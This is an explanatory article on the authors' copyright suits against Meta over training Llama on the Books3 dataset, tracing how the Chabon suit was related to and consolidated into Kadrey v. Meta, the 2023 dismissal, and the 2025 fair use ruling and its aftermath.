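# Chabon v. Meta and its consolidation into Kadrey v. Meta

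## The 2023 lawsuits by Kadrey and Chabon against Meta

*Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* is a copyright case in which thirteen authors accused Meta of copying their books without permission to train its Llama language models. It began as two proposed class actions. Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden filed the first in July 2023, and Michael Chabon and four other writers filed the second that September. The federal court in San Francisco combined them in December. Ten of the thirteen authors, including Ta-Nehisi Coates, Junot Díaz and Jacqueline Woodson, joined the case through the Chabon suit.

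### Llama and Books3

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that produce text in answer to a user's prompt. Meta released the first version, then spelled LLaMA, in February 2023. Engineers train such a model by running a very large body of text, the training dataset, through it while software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its predictions come closer to the word sequences in the text. Someone must first copy the text, usually by downloading it. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California later wrote in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* that a model's performance depends on the quantity and quality of its training data, and that companies had given in to the temptation to use copyrighted works without asking or paying.

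Authors could usually only guess whether a company had trained a model on their books, but Meta had published a paper on the first Llama model with a table of its training data. The table listed 85 gigabytes of "Books". Meta wrote that these came from Project Gutenberg, an archive of some 70,000 out-of-copyright books, and from Books3, a section of a public dataset called The Pile. Meta did not describe Books3 further, but Kadrey, Silverman and Golden pointed out in their *Complaint* (2023) that EleutherAI, the research organisation that assembled The Pile, had done so in its December 2020 paper introducing the dataset. EleutherAI wrote that Books3 was 108 gigabytes, about 12% of The Pile, and came from Bibliotik, a private site for sharing pirated books. The person who compiled Books3 had said publicly that it held all of Bibliotik, 196,640 books. The three authors could therefore search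 Books3 for their own titles, and they attached a list of the ones they found to the complaint.

The inference is strong, but it is not a title-by-title record of what Meta used to train the model. Books3 alone is larger than Meta's entire "Books" category, so Meta must have left some of it out. Duplicates may account for part of the difference. The *First Consolidated Amended Complaint* (2023), filed by Kadrey, Silverman, Golden and ten other authors, quotes an internet forum post in which the compiler of Books3, Shawn Presser, wrote that the Llama team had to remove duplicates. Meta did not disclose the training data for Llama 2, released in July 2023, as Insurance Journal noted. The complaint could therefore only assert "on information and belief" that the plaintiffs' books were in that dataset too, meaning that the plaintiffs believed this but did not know it at first hand.

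By then Books3 was disappearing from the web. The site The Eye, which hosted the copy that EleutherAI linked to, took it down in August 2023 after a notice from a Danish rights group, and the hosting service Hugging Face followed in October. The thirteen authors also quoted older messages from EleutherAI's public chat server that were not in the July complaint. In December 2020 Tim Dettmers, a Meta researcher, reported there that the company's lawyers had looked at the parts of The Pile and "recommended to avoid" the Bibliotik books. Meta trained Llama on those books two years later. The messages are relevant to what Meta knew about the legal risk, but they do not settle whether the copying was lawful. In the same conversation, an EleutherAI researcher called the law a grey area and thought the case for permitted use was very strong, even for Books3.

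### Why two groups of authors sued over the same thing

In a class action, a few people, called the named plaintiffs, sue on behalf of a much larger group with the same grievance. The complaint defines this group, but the suit remains a proposed class action until a judge certifies the class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The judge must find, among other things, that the class is too large for its members to sue individually in one case, that they share questions of law or fact, and that the named plaintiffs have claims typical of the class and will represent the other members adequately.

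In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Chabon and his fellow plaintiffs argued that a class action was justified because each author's damages were small compared with the expense of suing alone, and because separate suits could end in contradictory judgments.

Until a class is certified, an author outside the first suit has no say in how it is run and can file a second complaint about the same conduct, proposing the same class. Lawyers also have a reason to file again, because those appointed class counsel direct the litigation and can collect fees from any recovery. Kadrey, Silverman and Golden asked the judge to appoint their own lawyers to that role, and the Chabon writers made the same request in their OpenAI suit. Publishers Weekly, reporting on the Chabon suits, said lawyers commonly file numerous class actions that courts then consolidate.

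### The Kadrey complaint of July 2023

Kadrey, Silverman and Golden sued Meta on 7 July 2023. The novelists Kadrey and Golden based their claims on books including *Sandman Slim* and *Ararat*, respectively, and the comedian Silverman based hers on one book, *The Bedwetter*. Their lawyers were the Joseph Saveri Law Firm, a class action firm in San Francisco, and Matthew Butterick, a lawyer in Los Angeles. On 10 July, the firm announced that the suit sought compensation for the authors and an injunction against future harm (Joseph Saveri Law Firm, 2023).

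The fifteen-page complaint contains six claims:

1. Direct copyright infringement: Meta copied the authors' books to train Llama without permission, and the models are themselves unlawful derivative works, a term for works based on someone else's, such as translations and film adaptations.
2. Vicarious copyright infringement: every text that Llama produces is an infringing derivative work too, and Meta is liable for it because it controls the output and profits from it.
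3. Removal of copyright-management information: the training process discards the author's name, the title, the copyright notice and similar details, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects, and Meta falsely claimed sole copyright in Llama.
4. Unfair competition: Meta broke California's law on business practices by exploiting the books for its own gain and by letting Llama produce text without crediting the writers.
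5. Unjust enrichment: Meta obtained profits and other benefits from the authors' work that it would be unfair to let it keep.
6. Negligence: Meta owed the authors a duty of care in how it collected and used their books, and breached it by training Llama on them.

To prove the first half of claim one, the authors would have to show what Meta did with files, which Meta's own paper largely establishes. The second half and all of claim two depend on the theory that the model retains the "expressive information" of the books, so that the model and its output are versions of them. The authors offered no passage of Llama's output to support this. According to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta asked the court to dismiss everything except the claim about copying for training, which it preferred to fight later as fair use, the defence that permits some copying without permission. Chhabria dismissed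 the challenged claims that November.

Several lawyers told Publishers Weekly that the authors were unlikely to win even on the remaining claim. They pointed to earlier cases in which courts had accepted large-scale copying as fair use: Google's scanning of books for search, thumbnail images in a search engine, and a database of student essays for detecting plagiarism. In each of those cases, however, the copies were used to find or check existing works. A language model can write new text of the same kind as the books it learned from, so the precedents did not clearly settle whether Meta's copying was fair use.

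The three authors proposed a class of everyone living or based in the United States who owned a US copyright in any work that Meta had used to train LLaMA, except Meta's own people, government bodies and the court's staff. Elsewhere in the complaint they described the class members as book authors, but the definition has no such limit. They estimated that the class had "at least thousands" of members.

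### The Chabon complaint of September 2023

On 12 September 2023 Michael Chabon, David Henry Hwang, Matthew Klam, Rachel Louise Snyder and Ayelet Waldman filed a separate suit against Meta in the same federal district. Chabon won the Pulitzer Prize for fiction and wrote *The Amazing Adventures of Kavalier & Clay*. Hwang wrote the play *M. Butterfly*, and Snyder wrote *No Visible Bruises*, a book on domestic violence. Klam is a novelist and short-story writer, and Waldman is a novelist and screenwriter.

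Daniel Muller of Ventura Hersey & Muller, a San Jose firm, filed the complaint. The PacerMonitor docket also lists Bryan Clobes of Cafferty Clobes Meriwether & Sprengel as counsel for all five plaintiffs. PacerMonitor gives the case number as 4:23-cv-04663, while Law360's *Chabon et al v Meta Platforms Inc* (2023) gives 3:23-cv-04663. Both refer to the same suit; the first digit marks the court's division, 4 for Oakland and 3 for San Francisco. The clerk first assigned the case to Magistrate Judge Donna Ryu in Oakland, and it moved to Chhabria only after an order related it to Kadrey's suit.

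*Copy/Paste Copyright Suits by Authors Continue* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, called the new complaints against Meta and OpenAI nearly identical to those of Silverman's group, with only minor differences in phrasing. The passages reporters quoted support this. Kadrey's lawyers wrote that Meta had copied material "including books written by Plaintiffs"; the Chabon version, quoted in Gizmodo's *Pulitzer Winner Michael Chabon Sues Meta for Allegedly Using His Copyrighted Material*, changed "books" to "works". That change had a purpose, since one of the new plaintiffs was a playwright, and the summary of the suit in ClassAction.org's *Meta Used Copyrighted Works to Train AI Software LLaMA Without Permission* mentions screenplays as well as books. At the start of another sentence, "Nonetheless" became "Nevertheless".

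The five writers' complaint largely repeated Kadrey's. It traced LLaMA's training data from Meta's paper to Books3 and from Books3 to Bibliotik, cited the same figures of 85 gigabytes and 196,640 books, and brought the same six claims against Meta. The proposed class was also essentially the same, covering everyone in the United States with a US copyright in any work that Meta had used to train LLaMA within the limitations period. If their allegations were right, Chabon and the others already belonged to the class that Kadrey, Silverman and Golden had asked to represent two months earlier.

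The second suit added five named plaintiffs, a longer list of books and a second team of lawyers, but it did not enlarge the class or give the judge a new legal question. Other authors joined in October, doubling the five plaintiffs to ten. More plaintiffs can help a proposed class because the suit survives if one of them leaves, as the novelist Mona Awad had already done in a similar case against OpenAI. Saveri and Butterick had signed as counsel for their plaintiffs "and the Proposed Class", and Muller had described his own role similarly at the head of the Chabon writers' OpenAI complaint. No judge had yet chosen between the two teams, and the lawyers changed again later in the case.

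### The same writers' suit against OpenAI

People speak of the "Chabon suits" in the plural because the five writers sued OpenAI on 8 September, four days before they sued Meta. Muller and Clobes also signed the OpenAI complaint, and its six claims were of the same types as those against Meta. Silverman's group had sued both companies in July.

The evidence against OpenAI was weaker. OpenAI had disclosed that 16% of the training data for its GPT-3 model came from two collections it called Books1 and Books2, but never which books were in them. The Chabon writers inferred the source of Books2 from its size. An older dataset held about 7,000 books, and by OpenAI's figures Books2 was 42 times larger, or roughly 294,000 titles. They argued that only pirate libraries had ever offered so many. They also tested ChatGPT on their own work. It summarised *Kavalier & Clay*, listed six examples of trauma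 in the novel and wrote a paragraph in Chabon's style, and it did much the same for the other four writers. They took this as proof that OpenAI had trained its models on the books themselves, but a model could learn a good deal about a prize-winning novel from reviews and study guides. The FADER's *Authors sue Meta and OpenAI for copyright infringement* (2023) pointed out that, against Meta, the writers could rely on the company's admission that it had used The Pile.

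Chabon's suit against OpenAI never became part of *Kadrey v. Meta*. It joined two other authors' suits, Tremblay's and Silverman's, in *In re OpenAI ChatGPT Litigation*, before Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín. Law360's *Chabon et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2023) records that in April 2025 a federal panel sent the OpenAI copyright cases to New York for pretrial proceedings. The cases went to Judge Sidney Stein there, according to *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025), a chart from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks these lawsuits.

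## How the two cases became one

Chabon's suit against Meta lasted less than three months as a separate case. Judge Chhabria took it over as a related case in September 2023, and then dismissed most of the claims in the Kadrey suit. Chabon's suit became part of Kadrey in December, so the merged case began with only one claim.

### Relation in September 2023

When a judge relates two suits, both go to the same judge, but each keeps its own docket, parties and complaint. The San Francisco court's local rules set a two-part test, which Meta quoted in its *Notice of Related Cases* (2026) for some later suits. The suits must concern "substantially the same parties, property, transaction, or event", and it must be likely that keeping them before different judges would cause burdensome duplication or conflicting results.

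The Chabon complaint easily qualified as related to Kadrey because it largely repeated the earlier complaint. Law360's *Judge Relates Authors' AI Suits Against Meta For Copyright Infringement* (2023) reports that Silverman's group asked for the order relating the two cases. Chhabria granted it on 22 September, ten days after the Chabon writers sued, and their case moved to him from Magistrate Judge Donna Ryu. Her court had scheduled a first conference in Oakland for 20 December, but by then the case had become part of Kadrey.

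### The November 2023 dismissal

Meta filed its motion to dismiss on 18 September. Chhabria granted it in full on 20 November, in a four-page *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2023), leaving only the claim about copying books for training.

In one short paragraph, Chhabria called the theory that the Llama models were themselves derivative works "nonsensical". A derivative work must recast, transform or adapt an earlier one, and he saw no way to understand the models as an adaptation of any of the plaintiffs' books.

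Chhabria spent longer on the theory that every Llama output is an infringing derivative work. Meta could be vicariously liable only if its users had infringed, and the authors had not described the contents of any output. They replied that they did not need to show any similarity because Meta had copied their books in full during training. Chhabria disagreed, ruling that an output infringes as a derivative work only if it incorporates some portion of the book.

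The writers suing Meta relied on *Range Road Music v. East Coast Foods*, a 2012 appeal over songs performed in a bar, in which the court had not required proof of "substantial similarity". But the music companies had sent someone to the bar, who testified that the musicians played the protected songs, and the defendants offered no contrary evidence. The writers had no similar testimony about what Llama produced. Chhabria's reasoning left room for a complaint that identified outputs copying or closely resembling a plaintiff's book.

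Chhabria also dismissed the remaining claims. The authors had alleged no facts showing that Llama distributed their books, with or without the copyright notices, and their claim that Meta had falsely asserted copyright in Llama depended on the rejected derivative-work theory. Federal copyright law displaced the unjust enrichment and negligence claims because they sought to protect the same rights. It also displaced the unfair competition claim to the extent that it rested on the copying, and Chhabria found that the authors had not adequately alleged any separate fraud or unfairness. He dismissed the negligence claim with prejudice, so the authors could not bring it again. They had 21 days to try to fix the others.

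It is less clear how this ruling came to affect Chabon. Law360 reported the next day, in *Judge Dismisses 'Nonsensical' Copyright Claims For Meta's Use Of Books* (2023), that Chhabria had dismissed claims in two related class actions. Knowing Machines' *Chabon v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes a "joint motion to dismiss" that he granted against Chabon too. Yet the order carries only Kadrey's name and case number, never mentions Chabon, and rules on a motion that Meta filed four days before Chhabria related the suits. Meta and the Chabon writers may have agreed to let the ruling govern both cases, but the order shows no sign of this. Three weeks later, the Chabon writers filed a new complaint with Kadrey's group, and that complaint certainly ended their other claims.

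### The merger in December 2023

Rule 42(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge consolidate suits before the same court if they share a question of law or fact, even without the parties' consent. The rule also permits more limited steps, such as a joint hearing or trial, so cases described as "consolidated" may have merged to different degrees.

The Chabon case closed on 7 December 2023, according to PacerMonitor. The next day Cooley (2023), one of the law firms defending Meta, described the Kadrey case as consolidated with Chabon's. PacerMonitor's copy of the docket lists no filings after 20 September, so it does not show who asked for the consolidation, whether Meta agreed, or whether the order covered the whole case or only pretrial work. *Status of all copyright lawsuits v. AI (Feb. 18, 2024)* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024) reports that the parties in the parallel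 litigation against OpenAI agreed to consolidate. The parties in the Meta cases may have done the same, but the OpenAI agreement does not prove that they did.

On 11 December, the last of the 21 days that Chhabria had allowed for amending the Kadrey complaint, the thirteen authors filed the *First Consolidated Amended Complaint* under Kadrey's case number. It responded to his ruling and combined the suits. The authors kept only the claim of direct infringement, although they could have tried to rescue four of the five other claims, perhaps by adding examples of Llama's output. Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* described the change as authors trimming their copyright case.

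### What remains of a consolidated suit

The Supreme Court considered how far consolidation merges two suits in *Hall v. Hall* (2018), a family dispute from the US Virgin Islands. Ethlyn Hall had sued her son Samuel over his handling of her property. After she died, her daughter Elsa took over the suit, and Samuel sued Elsa separately. A judge consolidated the two cases and held one trial. Elsa lost her mother's case and appealed, but the appeals court dismissed her appeal because Samuel's case was still awaiting a new trial that the judge had ordered.

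The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that consolidated suits keep their separate identities, at least to the extent that the losing side may appeal as soon as its own case ends. Chief Justice John Roberts added that judges could still consolidate cases for "all purposes" where appropriate, but he did not say what else that might change.

Unlike the Halls' two suits, however, the Kadrey and Chabon suits shared a complaint after December 2023. An earlier Supreme Court decision, *Gelboim v. Bank of America* (2015), is closer on this point. It concerned multidistrict litigation, in which a federal panel sends cases from around the country to one judge for pretrial work. The Court noted that parties sometimes file a master complaint that replaces their individual ones, and that the judge may then treat the separate suits as merged until the pretrial work ends.

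If the same reasoning applies to *Kadrey v. Meta*, the ten authors from the Chabon suit had no separate case to appeal while the joint complaint was in force. The closed docket and the single case number support that reading. But in their *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), the authors and Meta still listed the Chabon suit under its own number, as one of the cases "related to" and consolidated with Kadrey's. This list is weak evidence against that reading, and the terms of the December order would be a better guide.

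The answer has not yet mattered. Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use in June 2025, but left open a claim about torrenting, a way of downloading files in which users normally also upload pieces to one another. The remaining authors from both original suits shared that claim, so neither suit had a final judgment that its plaintiffs could appeal under *Hall*. In June 2026 the authors instead asked for special permission to appeal part of the ruling early. Law360 reported that Chhabria told them on 8 July to wait until the issue could be appealed with other cases in a "tidy package".

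### The Huckabee and Farnsworth suits

Two more suits joined the case in 2024. Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, and other writers had sued in New York in October 2023. Chhabria could not consolidate a suit before another court, so their claims against Meta first had to move to California, and did so that December. A related case against Bloomberg stayed in New York. In February 2024 the transferred case was still separate, before Magistrate Judge Alex Tse.

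Chhabria consolidated the Huckabee suit with Kadrey's on 5 July 2024, according to Akin's *Further Consolidation of Meta Copyright Cases in California* (2024). Several plaintiffs were leaving at the same time, and he let the others amend the complaint to reflect this, but not to add substantive allegations. The new plaintiffs therefore had to accept the case largely as it stood, and Meta did not have to answer a new theory a year into the litigation. A ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) case list instead marks the Huckabee suit as dismissed without prejudice, which would have left the plaintiffs free to sue again. Akin's account is more reliable here, because the plaintiffs and Meta both listed the suit as consolidated in June 2026.

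A related case can be merged quickly, as the novelist Christopher Farnsworth's was. His suit first went to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín. On 3 October 2024, in a one-page *Referral for Purpose of Determining Relationship* (2024), she asked Chhabria to decide whether it was related to Kadrey's. Fifteen days later Chhabria consolidated the two and told the clerk to close Farnsworth's docket. In a warning quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria consolidates Kadrey, Farnsworth suits v. Meta* (2024), he said that if the addition delayed the schedule at all, he would restore Farnsworth's suit as a separate case and pause it until he had dealt with Kadrey's. Little time remained, as the period for gathering evidence ended eight weeks after the consolidation.

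### Later suits that stayed separate

From late 2025 Chhabria took on more suits against Meta without merging them into Kadrey's. In November the publisher of *Entrepreneur* magazine asked for its suit to be related to Kadrey's. Entrepreneur Media's *Corrected Administrative Motion to Consider Whether Cases Should Be Related* (2025) argued that Chhabria already knew the facts and that a second judge would have to repeat his work. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Entrepreneur Media v. Meta seeks to be related case to Kadrey* (2025) questioned whether the cases were close enough, because the parties and the alleged harm might differ too much. It cited a New York judge's recent refusal to relate Encyclopaedia Britannica's suit against the AI company Perplexity to an earlier one by Dow Jones. Chhabria nevertheless related Entrepreneur Media's case.

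Chicken Soup for the Soul, the company behind the book series, had sued Meta and other companies together. Chhabria split up that suit on his own initiative and kept the part against Meta. In May 2026 Meta asked him to relate it to Kadrey's, along with a suit by a plaintiff named Cambronne, and both sets of plaintiffs consented. By late June he had related those two suits and one by the publisher Cognella to Kadrey's.

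These four cases were not class actions. Meta called the first three plaintiffs "preemptive opt outs" from Kadrey's proposed class, meaning they had chosen to sue for themselves before a judge decided whether there would be a class. That may explain why they stayed separate, since a publisher that wants its own lawyers and damages has little to gain from joining a complaint that others control. The Chabon writers, by contrast, had proposed essentially the same class as the Kadrey plaintiffs.

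Class status cannot be the whole explanation, because Chhabria later related proposed class actions without immediately merging them either. On 22 October 2026 he related one by Elsevier and other publishers, and on 28 October another by Hobbs and fellow plaintiffs. Both had come from New York. The second order also covered suits by two individual authors, Older and Sheard. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026), the cases moved to Chhabria, the parties had to reschedule their hearings before him, and most other deadlines stayed in force. The plaintiffs did not have to file a joint complaint.

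### The dispute over shared depositions

Related cases can run closely together. Chhabria gave the Chicken Soup, Cambronne and Cognella suits the same schedule as Entrepreneur Media's, and he had already aligned the remaining expert and summary judgment deadlines in Kadrey with that schedule. In May 2026 he ordered that the Kadrey authors receive all the evidence gathered in the four separate suits. A disagreement remained about depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial.

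Federal rules normally allow seven hours with each witness. The four separate plaintiffs still had time to use that allowance, but in Kadrey the period for gathering evidence had closed in December 2024, and the authors needed Chhabria's permission for anything more. In the *Joint Case Management Statement*, each side set out a plan for coordinating the five cases:

| | The plaintiffs' plan | Meta's plan |
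|---|---|---|
| Time with an individual Meta witness | Seven hours across the cases, or nine if other plaintiffs formally joined the deposition | The normal federal limit, divided equally among the plaintiffs taking part |
| Role of the Kadrey authors | Could ask questions if the plaintiff who called the deposition gave them some of its time | Could attend, but needed permission from Meta or the judge to take part |

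The plaintiffs argued that nine hours was a concession. The cases "are not consolidated", they wrote, so each of the four could already question the same person for seven hours. Meta replied that their plan would burden it heavily, especially in depositions where a representative testifies on Meta's behalf. Each plaintiff would get seven hours of that testimony, for a total of 28 hours if all four asked for it. The Kadrey authors had already questioned 25 Meta witnesses, and Meta expected the new questions to be virtually identical.

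Meta had a point about the repetition, but most of the earlier depositions took place before the authors learned about Meta's torrenting and who was involved. Stephen Roller, a former Meta employee, had testified that he did not recall downloading LibGen, a large pirate library. According to the authors, Meta later disclosed that he had torrented at least 40 terabytes from it. Meta did not object to a new deposition of Roller, though it reserved the right to contest its length and scope.

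The Kadrey authors also worried that at summary judgment, when a judge can decide claims without a trial, Meta might use testimony from sessions in which they could not ask questions. They wanted either a chance to question those witnesses or a ruling that Meta could not use the answers against them. They planned to ask Chhabria to adopt the plaintiffs' plan on 1 July.

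## Which authors were plaintiffs, and whom the fair use ruling bound

Thirteen authors filed the joint complaint in December 2023. By the time the plaintiffs argued over depositions in 2026, two of those authors had left and two others had joined, so there were still thirteen.

### Changes in the list of plaintiffs

The table follows the named plaintiffs from the first suit to 2026, with one book for each author as the complaints name it.

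| Date | Change | Named plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2023 | Richard Kadrey (*Sandman Slim*), Sarah Silverman (*The Bedwetter*) and Christopher Golden (*Ararat*) sue Meta | 3 |
| 12 September 2023 | Michael Chabon (*The Amazing Adventures of Kavalier & Clay*), David Henry Hwang (*M. Butterfly*), Matthew Klam (*Who is Rich?*), Rachel Louise Snyder (*No Visible Bruises*) and Ayelet Waldman (*Love and Other Impossible Pursuits*) file the second suit | 5 in the Chabon suit |
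| By 6 October 2023 | Ta-Nehisi Coates (*The Beautiful Struggle*), Junot Díaz (*Drown*), Andrew Sean Greer (*The Confessions of Max Tivoli*), Laura Lippman (*After I'm Gone*) and Jacqueline Woodson (*Brown Girl Dreaming*) join the second suit | 5 + 5 = 10 in the Chabon suit |
| 11 December 2023 | Both groups file a joint complaint | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| 2024 | Chabon and Waldman leave; Lysa TerKeurst (*Embraced*) arrives from the Huckabee suit | 13 − 2 + 1 = 12 |
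| January 2025 | Christopher Farnsworth (*The President's Vampire*) joins the complaint | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| By June 2026 | Three authors' companies join | 13 authors + 3 companies = 16 |

Law360 reported on 6 October 2023, two months before the cases were consolidated, that Coates, Greer, Woodson and other authors had joined the proposed class actions against both Meta and OpenAI.

Chabon had left by 5 July 2024, the day Judge Chhabria consolidated the Huckabee suit. According to Akin, Chabon and Huckabee were among several plaintiffs who voluntarily dismissed their claims with prejudice. Akin did not mention Waldman. A marked-up copy of the *Third Amended Consolidated Complaint* (2025) shows that Waldman's name was already missing from the previous version, but not when she left or on what terms. Neither source explains why any of them left. The fair use ruling cannot have been Chabon's reason,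 because it came almost a year after the consolidation.

Farnsworth's suit became part of the case in October 2024, but his name entered the joint complaint only with the January 2025 revision.

The three companies are Eleven Eleven O'Clock Corporation, Daring Greatly Corporation and BCP Literary, Inc. The *Joint Case Management Statement* lists them directly after Silverman, Golden and Coates, respectively. They probably joined with the fourth amended complaint of April 2026, since Meta referred to its "new claims, parties and allegations". They were likely added because only the owner of a right under a copyright can sue for its infringement, and some writers hold their copyrights through a company. Naming both the writer and the company guards against the objection that the wrong one sued.

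### What a named plaintiff had to prove

An author suing for infringement must show that they own a valid copyright and that protected material was copied from the work. For a US work, the owner must normally also register the copyright before suing. The *First Consolidated Amended Complaint* therefore describes each plaintiff nearly identically, as owning registered copyrights in "multiple works", or in Silverman's case one. Prizes and sales do not matter here. The complaint names Díaz's *Drown* and Greer's *The Confessions of Max Tivoli*, although both men won the Pulitzer Prize for other books.

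Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of books whose copyrights the authors held, and it did not dispute that they had made out a basic case of infringement by reproduction. The dispute was over Meta's fair use defence.

The plaintiffs' fame brought the case publicity, much of it through writers from the Chabon suit. In June 2026, the summary of MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) began with Coates, Díaz and Lippman and left out Kadrey, for whom the case is named. In a footnote to his fair use ruling, Chhabria wrote that the law does not give authors more or less protection based on their popularity. But he added that different works may have different markets, and his ruling depended on markets.

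### The ruling of June 2025

Both sides asked for summary judgment on fair use. On 25 June 2025, Judge Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on the claim that it had infringed copyright by copying the authors' books to train Llama.

The Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh. Chhabria found that the first, the purpose of the use, favoured Meta. He considered the use "highly transformative" because people read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education, whereas Llama can edit an email, translate a passage or write a skit. The second factor, the nature of the works, favoured the plaintiffs because their books were creative, but courts rarely give it much weight. On the third, the amount copied, he accepted that Meta had reason to copy whole books, since a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one.

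The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the original work, and Chhabria treated it as the most important. Because Meta's position on the first factor was so strong, the authors had to win decisively on this one. He considered three ways in which training might harm their market:

1. **Reproduction.** Readers might get the books from Llama instead of buying them. Meta's expert could not make any Llama model produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from a plaintiff's book. The authors' expert got 50 from the model most prone to copying, in 60% of tests. Chhabria found this too little to matter.
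2. **Lost licence fees.** Meta might have paid to train on the books, and it had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Chhabria rejected this theory as circular. Anyone who copies without permission could have paid for permission, so if the missing fee counted as harm, the copyright owner would win this factor every time.
3. **Market dilution.** People might use Llama to produce huge numbers of competing books. These need not copy any passage from the originals to take sales from them.

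The authors relied mainly on the second theory, but Chhabria thought the third would often succeed in cases like theirs. A person who copies a work usually makes one competing work, which rarely does much damage, while a language model can generate millions. Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had dismissed this concern in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors against another AI company, comparing the competition to the results of teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because one person with a language model can produce countless books with very little of the time and creativity that writing normally takes.

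The thirteen authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or their own motion. When Meta pointed out that they had no evidence of lost sales, they referred briefly to an expert's account of AI-generated books flooding Amazon. Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write such books, whether those books competed with the plaintiffs' own, and how many sales they took. He also wanted a comparison with what would happen if companies could not train models on copyrighted books. A model trained only on out-of-copyright books might still produce competing books, and the authors could blame Meta's copying only for the additional harm.

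Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales. Chhabria acknowledged that the finding covered only a short period and could not rule out later harm. Meta also had the burden of proving fair use. But the plaintiffs had no data to counter Meta's, and Chhabria would not let them rely on speculation. He conceded that the result "may be in significant tension with reality".

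### Whether well-known authors were a handicap

Chhabria described the plaintiffs as "mostly famous fiction writers", and he expected dilution to hurt such writers least because readers looking for a particular author will probably not accept a substitute. He wrote that AI-generated books would hardly affect sales of Agatha Christie but could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He also wondered whether everyone who wanted to read Silverman's memoir would still prefer it to an AI-generated comic memoir. He warned that authors whose works face no meaningful competition from AI may be unable to defeat a fair use defence.

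On that reasoning, prizewinners are a poor choice of plaintiffs for proving dilution, but these authors lost for other reasons. The theories about reproduction and licence fees would have failed for an unknown writer too. A dilution claim on the same thin record would also have failed, because Chhabria had no sales evidence to weigh. He wrote that the fourth factor would have gone to trial if there had been any evidence on which a jury could have found for the authors.

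Some of the thirteen plaintiffs were also more vulnerable to competition than others. Chhabria thought typical romance and spy novels were vulnerable, and several plaintiffs write genre fiction. Lippman writes crime, Golden writes horror and Kadrey writes fantasy. Chhabria left open how vulnerable the markets for Klam's short stories and Snyder's book on domestic violence were. Fame would have been a real handicap for some plaintiffs only if they had tried to prove lost sales book by book.

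### Why the ruling bound only thirteen authors

Chhabria had not certified a class ("This is not a class action," he wrote), so the ruling affected the rights of only the thirteen named authors, not of anyone else whose books Meta had used. TerKeurst and Farnsworth were among the thirteen, but Chabon and Waldman were not. Chabon had already given up his claims, so being outside the ruling did not help him.

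Judges usually decide whether to certify a class before they decide who wins. Class members must then choose whether to opt out before they know the result, and those who stay are bound by it, win or lose. If the judge rules on the named plaintiffs' claims first, the other members can wait for the result, then bring their own suits after a loss or join a class that has, in effect, already won. Lawyers call this "one-way intervention", and defendants can normally object to it.

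Meta gave up that protection when it proposed that Chhabria decide the thirteen authors' claims before considering a class, and he agreed. He explained the tradeoff again in a March 2026 order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Meta could try to defeat the suit without first spending heavily on gathering evidence about a class, but a victory would not bind the other class members.

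The waiver would have mattered most if the authors had won. Meta remained open to other suits after it won because Chhabria had ruled before certifying a class, as Meta wanted. The authors treated the two points as one in the *Joint Case Management Statement*, arguing that by "waiving one-way intervention" Meta had accepted the risk of more suits and more requests for evidence.

Other copyright owners also sued, including Elsevier and other publishers, whose claims over training were like those on which Meta had defeated the thirteen authors. Textbook authors filed another proposed class action in California, according to Law360's *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training*. Chhabria's order lists in detail the market evidence such plaintiffs need. The first trial, in Entrepreneur Media's suit, is due to begin on 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the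 first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). If Entrepreneur Media settles, the next individual suit will take that trial date.

A class settlement is expensive, but it resolves the claims of every class member who has not opted out. In July 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with a class of authors and copyright owners, according to the National Law Review. Meta paid the thirteen authors nothing under the 2025 ruling, but that ruling did not resolve other authors' claims.

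### The request for an early appeal

In July 2025 Meta asked Chhabria to enter a partial final judgment, which would have let the authors appeal the training ruling much sooner, while he paused the rest of the case. The authors wanted to continue with their claim that Meta had uploaded their books. Meta said they had changed their minds, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey, Meta disagree on how to proceed after Judge Chhabria's partial summary* (2025), but the authors denied having taken a position earlier.

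On 8 June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria to certify part of his ruling for an interlocutory appeal, which is an appeal before the case ends. Federal law requires that the appeal involve a controlling question of law, that there be substantial ground for disagreement about the answer, and that an immediate appeal be likely to help end the litigation. Chhabria had warned at a hearing that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, seldom accepts such appeals.

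The authors asked only whether downloading books from a pirate library can be fair use because Meta later trained AI with them. They did not ask the appeals court to review the ruling on market dilution but reserved the right to do so later, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026).

Their best argument was that two judges of the same court had disagreed. Chhabria held that he had to judge the downloads by their final purpose, training. In *Bartz*, Alsup had written that pirating books available for purchase was "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company immediately used the copies for a transformative purpose and then discarded them.

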